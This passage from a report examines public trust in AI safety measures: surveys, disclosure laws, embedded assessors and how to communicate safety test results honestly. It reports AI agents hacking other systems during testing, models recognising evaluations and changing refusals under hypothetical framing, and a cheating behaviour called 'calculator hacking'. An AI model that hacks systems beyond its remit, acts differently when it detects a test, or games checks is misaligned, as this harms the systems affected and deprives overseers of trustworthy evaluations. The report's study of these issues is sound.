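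Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI requires regulation at all, and found that neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms predicted people's answers. Americans were among the strongest supporters of regulation in the seven countries studied, although they have very little faith in their government's ability to regulate AI responsibly. Demand for regulation seems to come mainly from fear of AI. People who fear AI and distrust both the companies and the government may strongly support a law and still not feel reassured when it passes.

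### What people say would raise their trust

Pollsters rarely ask people directly whether a safety measure would make them more trusting. Just Capital, an American organisation that rates companies' conduct, asked this about a pause in AI development in *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). Its online survey of 1,000 adults on 18 August found that 72% supported pausing or slowing development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully.

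| Would a pause increase your trust? | In AI models | In AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| A lot | 17% | 18% |
| A little | 38% | 33% |
| Total | 55% | 51% |

Most people who expected to trust AI more expected only a small increase. Of those who said a pause would make no difference, 43% said they would still distrust AI, and 23% said they already trusted it.

These answers are predictions, and people may predict their own reactions badly. The news readers described earlier, for example, wanted detailed AI labels but trusted less when they got them. Someone who has just endorsed a pause also has a reason to say it would do some good. The survey did not use a probability sample, and Just Capital sells companies a service that compares their disclosures with what the public expects, so it benefits if companies believe they can earn trust this way.

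The question also didn't specify what the evaluations would find. A careful evaluation might show that a model is dangerous, in which case people should trust it less. Respondents who expected to become more trusting either assumed the results would be good or valued the checking itself, much as people in the Singapore experiment valued explanations they hadn't read.

Just Capital found no agreement on who should do the checking. The most popular choice was a federal agency like the one that approves medicines, but only 23% of people chose it. Another 18% chose an industry coalition of AI technology leaders, and 20% were not sure. Among people who used AI every day, 29% chose the industry coalition. A government that sets up any of these bodies will therefore have to persuade most people that it is the right one.

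### Does it help to say that safeguards exist?

One experiment suggests that announcing safeguards may win a company little support. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI researchers and members of the American public in May 2024 about whether AI could come to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Respondents imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and believing that its largest AI model had such experiences, then rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

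One group read that the company had no safeguards or norms to make painful experiences less likely for the AI. Another read that it did have safeguards, and a third read nothing about them.

| What people read | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards in place | −0.70 | −0.60 |
| Nothing about safeguards | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Safeguards in place | 0.25 | 0.54 |

Telling people there were no safeguards reduced support a lot, while telling them there were some barely increased it compared with saying nothing about safeguards. That small difference was not statistically significant when the public and the researchers were analyzed together.

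Dreksler and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps people assume that a large company has safeguards unless they hear otherwise, so they learned nothing new from the announcement. In the same survey, 85% of the public thought developers should already be putting safeguards in place against the risks of such systems. Mentioning safeguards may also have reminded people that the AI might suffer, which cancelled out the reassurance. Asking the people who read nothing whether they had assumed there were safeguards would help decide between these explanations.

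The safeguards in this experiment protected the AI rather than the public, and participants rated their support for a project rather than their trust in a company. The result may not apply to safeguards against hacking or weapons. If it does, a company with no safeguards can win almost as much public approval by saying nothing as a careful company can by describing its safeguards. The company without safeguards would then gain little approval by disclosing that it has none, which is an argument for making disclosure compulsory.

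### What the laws require

Several new laws require some disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York and California laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) covers the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | In force | Main duties or powers |
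|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | August 2026, for the powers listed here | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers |

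The EU allows much larger fines than New York. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Requiring AI companies to publish a safety framework makes it easier to catch them breaking their own promises, but it doesn't ensure that the promises are any good. Illinois is the first state to require annual outside audits of large AI developers, and the audits are more than a year away.

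The reporting deadlines could make a more immediate difference. OpenAI took four weeks to email the Australian government after recording the Medicare breach, far longer than the deadlines of 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. But it is uncertain whether the breach would have been reportable, and a report to an American state would not by itself have warned Services Australia.

### Has trust risen where there are rules?

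No study seems to have isolated the effect of any of these laws on trust in AI developers. Existing surveys mostly measure trust in governments to regulate AI, and they took place before the laws' main powers took effect.

International survey figures are consistent with the idea that strict regulation increases trust, but they do not establish it. Stanford HAI reports a Pew survey of 25 countries from spring 2025, in which a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, against 37% for the United States and 27% for China. By then, the EU had passed the most comprehensive AI law of the three. However, people may have trusted the EU for reasons unrelated to AI, and some were judging their own institutions. Trust also varied within the EU, where Germans and the Dutch were among the most trusting and Greeks and Italians among the least.

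The Ipsos survey that Stanford HAI uses for trust in national governments provides evidence to the contrary. The EU's AI Act applies in both Poland and Hungary, but 61% of Poles trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 33% of Hungarians. Trust was highest in Singapore, where, according to Bullock and colleagues, the government has let companies test AI services on a small scale under supervision. People's general opinion of their government probably affects these answers more than its AI laws do.

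A better test may be possible in the United States. Anthropic surveyed people in November and December 2025, just before California's law came into force, with a target of about 1,000 respondents in most states. It plans to repeat the survey. Researchers could then compare how trust changed in California with how it changed in states that have no such law, and do the same for New York and Illinois after January.

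The comparison could easily miss a real effect, because people in Texas can read a safety framework that California forces a company to publish. A change of two or three points would also be hard to detect, since the margin of error for California alone is 2.6 points. Researchers would need to ask people whether they have heard of SB 53, because many Californians probably haven't, and a law that people don't know about can affect their trust only indirectly, through the way companies behave.

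A disclosure law that works may lower trust in AI companies by revealing hidden incidents. Researchers could account for this by asking separately whether people trust the developers and whether they expect to hear about a serious problem, because the law might raise that expectation even as trust in the developers falls.

### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also voluntarily given outside assessors access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

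OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Access like this can reveal things that no outsider could learn from a published report, as METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report showed. But the conditions limit what the public can conclude. An assessor may never see a problem outside the agreed scope. Redactions can leave readers unable to check a conclusion. A delay matters most when a model is about to be released, because people may start using it before they can read about its flaws.

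Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Both have close access to the organization they assess, but bank examiners represent a public authority that can punish the bank and doesn't need its permission, whereas METR needs Anthropic's. An assessor in that position may hesitate to publish something that would mean losing future access, even if nobody pressures it.

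AI companies stand to gain from being associated with independent experts, because Americans trust those experts far more than they trust the companies. No experiment appears to have tested how much of that trust carries over to a company when people hear that experts have examined its models, or whether people ask what the experts were allowed to see.

### When oversight itself reassures too much

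Critics could object that weak oversight is worse than it looks because it lets developers describe a system as "independently assessed" or say that it "complies with the law." These phrases are short, true and reassuring, and most people who hear them will not know how little they may mean.

The assessor in the first section's Bayes calculation illustrates the danger, again with invented numbers. It called 90% of sound systems safe and 20% of unsound ones, so its approval raised a listener's confidence in the system from 50% to 82%. Now suppose that half of the unsound systems have serious flaws only outside the assessor's agreed scope, and that it calls these systems safe as often as sound ones. It will then call 55% of all unsound systems safe, and its approval should raise the listener's confidence only to 62%. A listener who hears of the approval but not the scope will be 20 points too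 confident, even though the assessor was honest.

Checks based only on documents have a similar weakness, because a company can get a perfect score without anyone testing a model. Just Capital scored 1,002 large American companies yes or no on nine AI topics, such as whether they had a policy about preventing harm. Only Salesforce scored on all nine, and half of the companies disclosed nothing on any of them. Just Capital deliberately chose broad criteria because it wanted a first look at what companies disclose.

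Weak oversight could also reduce the pressure for stronger oversight. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of slowing AI development. If a modest audit made people more trusting, fewer might ask for a thorough one. This is speculative, since the survey shows only a correlation, and in the experiments described earlier, good news about AI did little to weaken support for regulation.

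The objection is strongest against oversight that can only produce good news. If every company receives a certificate, the public learns nothing about any of them from it. METR's work at Anthropic was limited, but it produced unwelcome news, and without it the public would have had only the company's more reassuring version. The objection is therefore a good reason to state an assessment's limits next to its conclusion, rather than to do without assessors.

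The EU may soon provide a test of how outside oversight affects trust. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, after their AI agents hacked other systems during testing. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), some lawyers argue that the EU law's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, Europeans who felt safer because the EU can inspect AI models were wrong to think this power covered the incidents most likely to worry them.

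## How to explain a safety measure without overstating it

Whether a developer or an outside assessor tests an AI system, someone has to explain the result to people who will read a few sentences at most. Health communicators have had this problem with drugs and vaccines for decades, and AI developers can learn a lot from them.

### Five rules for presenting evidence

Blastland and co-authors published five rules for evidence communication in *Nature* in 2020. According to Kerr and colleagues, the rules draw on ethics and professional experience as well as research.

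| Rule | Applied to an AI safety measure |
|---|---|
| Inform, not persuade | Help people decide for themselves whether to rely on the model |
| Offer balance, not false balance | Describe the measure's costs as well as its benefits, and say which way the evidence points |
| Disclose uncertainties | Say how far the true failure rate could be from the test result |
| State evidence quality | Say how good the test was and who ran it |
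| Inoculate against misinformation | Correct likely misunderstandings in advance |

The first rule is the hardest one for a company to follow when it is selling a product. But Kerr and colleagues point out that a text could give all the recommended information and still end with an openly stated recommendation. For example, a developer could describe a test's limits and then explain why it released the model anyway.

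A calm tone is easier to achieve than a balanced description of outcomes. *Quality Assessment of Official Online Cancer Screening Information Materials in Europe* examined 182 official documents and found neutral language in 79% of them. Only 3% fully described outcomes as both gains and losses, for example by giving both the number of people who survive and the number who die.

Readers seem to consider evidence quality when they are told about it. In an experiment in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, people trusted a claim about eye protection and COVID-19 more when the evidence was labeled high quality than when it was labeled low quality. A developer may therefore lose some trust by admitting that a test is weak. But in the vaccine and nuclear power trials described earlier, readers on average trusted texts that followed all five rules at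 least as much as persuasive ones.

### Numbers that people understand

People often find a risk easier to understand as a count, such as "3 in 1,000" (a natural frequency), than as a percentage. *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format* summarises a systematic review that found this advantage. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, also favoured natural frequencies after a randomised trial about cholesterol drugs. However, *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* calls the evidence inconclusive because some studies favour percentages.

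Researchers agree more that relative risks can mislead, because they give a change without the starting point. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of breast cancer screening, which sounds very effective if it "reduces the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%". The same data mean one fewer death from the disease per 1,000 women, a fall from about 4 to 3.

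AI developers can make a small improvement sound large by reporting only the percentage reduction. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), the improvement that safety reports most often claim is a 50% reduction in harm. That could mean a fall from 2 dangerous answers in 100 to 1 in 100, or from 2 in a million to 1 in a million.

*Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients* reports that 61% to 65% of cancer patients understood frequencies with small denominators, such as 1 in 5, but only 36% understood those with large denominators. The patients also disagreed about what words such as "good" meant, so a developer that calls a risk "very low" should add a number.

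### What 300 clean tests can show

Suppose testers send a model 300 requests for help making chemical weapons, and it refuses them all. The developer then writes, "Our model is safe. It gave no dangerous answer in testing."

Doctors have long had to interpret similar claims about drugs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. It also gives the rule of three for interpreting a result of zero. If an event happened in none of *n* tests, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. For 300 tests, that is about 1%.

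A model that fails a fraction *p* of the time has a 1 − *p* chance of passing one test and a (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row. The chance of passing all 300 is 5% when *p* is 0.99%, and it is lower for a model with a higher failure rate. The "three" in the rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| If the true failure rate is | Chance that 300 tests find no failure | Expected failures in a million similar requests |
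|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 10 |

So the result is compatible with as many as 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. The 1% is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower or even zero. It applies only to requests for help with chemical weapons, which hardly any users make, and not to ordinary conversations.

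The test is still useful. Suppose a listener thinks the model is equally likely to have a failure rate of zero or 1 in 100. By the Bayes calculation in the first section, 300 refusals should make the listener about 95% confident that the model never fails. But if the alternative is a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the same result raises that confidence only from 50% to 51%.

For chemical weapons, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could matter a great deal. Kaur calculates that showing with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than this would take 29,956 tests without a failure. The largest of the eight public test sets in Kaur's paper has 2,100 questions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of requests, whereas models in use handle billions a day.

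### When the 1% limit is too low

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that real requests resemble them, and that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. AI tests can easily violate all three.

Testers often write several versions of one question, so the answers tend to be correlated. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions per question and *ρ* is the correlation between their answers. With ten versions and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 300 tests count as about 158 independent tests, and the limit rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. If the model always treated all ten versions alike, they would count as only 30, and the limit would be about 10%.

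It is harder to establish whether the tests resemble real requests. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Most of the queries were ordinary, though, so the test prompts might still resemble what attackers write. Unless there is reason to think they do, the 1% limit applies only to the kind of request tested.

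Models can also often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's range, the newest model did best.

A model that can recognise a test will not necessarily behave differently in it, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on this as mixed. But small changes in how a request is presented can change a model's response. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 models and found that outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when requests were framed as hypothetical. In most of their 140 comparisons on one set of harmful requests, the framing had no statistically significant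 effect, but in the worst case compliance rose by 30 points. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct for the effect of framing.

OpenAI's researchers have tried to reduce the last two problems by testing with real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. They used the number of bad replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave, then checked the prediction after release. Most predictions were within two to five times the real rate. The worst one for GPT-5.4 was for a type of cheating called "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate.

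Predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. Still, a company that publishes a prediction and then the actual figure lets outsiders judge how much to trust its next one.

### Rewriting the claim

The developer should first remove the word "safe", because no test of chemical weapons requests can show that a model is safe in general. Then it should say what it tested, including the version and the date. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) explains that a company can change a model's weights, filters or instructions without changing the model's name. The developer could then write, "In November 2026, we sent version 2.1 of our chatbot 300 requests for help making chemical weapons."

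The explanation then gives the finding, "It refused all of them", and what it leaves open. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on content moderation, recommends distinguishing a search that found nothing from one that could not have found much, and deciding where to draw the line between them before looking at the data. Here the test could have detected common failures but not rare ones. A failure rate is clearer written as "1 in 100" than as "10,000 in a million".

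The developer should also list the important things it did not test. A specific limit, such as "we tried only English", is more useful to readers than "further research is needed", which would be true of any test. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that many publications stress the importance of saying where uncertainty comes from.

The statement "Independent experts reviewed our model" does not identify who checked the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that companies' system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods. Readers need to know whether the evaluators ran their own tests or only read the company's results. If nobody outside the company was involved, the company should say so.

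The remaining additions are what happens if the safeguard fails and when the company will revise the statement. To follow the rule about balance, it should mention what the safeguard costs users as well. With some more invented details, the final text could read:

> Between 2 and 6 November 2026, our staff sent version 2.1 of our chatbot 300 requests for help making chemical weapons, and it refused all of them. This test was too small to rule out rare failures. The chatbot might still help with up to about 1 in 100 requests like these, though the true number may be much lower. We tried only single messages in English, not long conversations, other languages or the tricks a determined attacker might use. The chatbot may also have refused more often than usual because it detected the test. In a separate test, it wrongly refused 6 of 100 harmless chemistry questions. Our staff wrote the requests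 and judged the answers, and nobody outside the company has checked them. If the chatbot does give dangerous instructions, a filter should block them, but we have not measured how often the filter fails. Once someone has the instructions, we cannot take them back. We will repeat the test for every new version and correct this page within a week if we learn of a way around the safeguard.

Writing this text also reveals work the company hasn't done. Someone who has to write that nobody has measured how effective the filter is may well ask for a measurement before publication.

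### Checking what readers conclude

The company cannot tell whether other people will understand its text just by reading it. Asking them whether it was clear isn't enough either, because people can feel that they understood something and be wrong. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* (Aubertin, Frese and colleagues, 2023) is a better model. This randomised pilot study presented numbers in three formats and compared how well lay readers understood them and how they perceived the risk.

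A developer could compare the original sentence with the new text in the kind of randomised experiment proposed earlier. The wrong answers should show whether people are too confident or too worried.

| Question | Right answer | Too confident | Too worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often would the chatbot help with requests like those in the test? | Unknown, but probably no more than 1 time in 100 | Never | 1 time in 100 |
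| What did the test show about requests in Spanish? | Nothing | It refuses them too | It helps with them |
| How many of its everyday answers are dangerous? | The test doesn't show this | None | 1 in 100 |

With 400 readers per version, the difference in the share of right answers would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The company should decide in advance how many overconfident readers would lead it to rewrite the text. It can't expect everyone to answer correctly, since nearly a third of the cancer patients did not understand risks even in the best format.

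Another comparison would show whether readers take in the size of the test. Some could read that the test used 30,000 requests rather than 300, which would lower the limit from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. If both groups are equally confident, the number has no effect. This is plausible, since the width of a range mattered little to readers in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments.

### Objections to candour

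Numbers frighten some people. In the focus groups described in *Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side-effects information*, figures for the side effects of medicines worried some participants, and some dismissed the figures as inaccurate. Part of this fear may come from misunderstanding, which a developer can reduce by making clear that "1 in 100" refers to requests for weapons. Some people may stay worried even after they understand the text, and the developer has no good reason to talk them out of it. A description of one test is much less alarming than the executives' warnings about extinction or mass unemployment.

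A more cynical objection is that candour can be marketing. A company could publish the text above about its best test and say nothing about its worst. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns of "safetywashing", in which developers treat complete documentation as proof of rigorous testing. Kaur proposes that, before testing, developers register the kinds of harm they will test for and the results that would stop a release. Journalists and regulators could then see which results were missing. Most developers don't yet publish enough for this to work. In nine developer documents, Kaur found only one harm rate given with the exact numbers of failures and tests.

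The company should not publish the 300 requests or describe an unfixed weakness, because those details would help attackers. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep test questions under controlled access, partly because public tests lose their value over time. Admitting that nobody tested other languages gives attackers a hint, but they could try another language in a few minutes without it. If the company knows of a serious weakness, it should not leave readers thinking that it knows of none. It could say that one exists and promise details after the repair.

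The strongest objection is probably that people don't read long caveats. In the vaccine trial, Kerr and colleagues found that readers considered the longer, balanced text slightly more effort to read than the persuasive one, but reported understanding both equally well. Those readers had agreed to take part in a study, so the result may not apply to people scrolling through the news.

The company should therefore state the most important limits straight after the result and keep both short enough to quote: "Our chatbot refused all 300 requests for help making chemical weapons in a test by our own staff. The test was too small to rule out rare failures and covered only single messages in English." The company could link this short version to the full text and test both versions on readers. If it has room for only one sentence, it could leave out the result, because the result alone would probably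 reassure people too much.

### What American law requires

American advertising law requires much less than the five rules do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, expects companies to have evidence for objective advertising claims before they make them. "It refused all 300 requests" is objective because someone could check it, while "We take safety seriously" is probably too vague to need evidence.

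Like the developer with 300 tests in the invented example, Workado, the subject of an FTC case, made a broad claim about a tool that worked in a narrow area. The company advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, according to the law firm Benesch. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* explains the FTC's allegation that the developers had trained or tuned the underlying model to work effectively only on academic writing. On other text, its accuracy was about 53%, hardly better than guessing.

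The FTC approved a final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *Government puts AI companies on notice about boastful advertising*. Workado may make claims about its tool's effectiveness only if they are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. The company paid no fine, but had to notify customers and accept monitoring.

In August 2026, the FTC (2026) also finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. It had accused them of deceiving customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening".

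Both cases concerned what a product could do, so they leave some doubt about how the FTC would treat a claim that an AI model is safe. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency confirmed on 30 September it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. That investigation is about risks to consumers and may not deal with advertising.

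The evidence requirement could even encourage vagueness. A company must be able to support an exact test result if it publishes one, but it has much less to prove if it only says its model was "built with safety in mind." Cautious lawyers may prefer the vaguer sentence, although it tells the public almost nothing.
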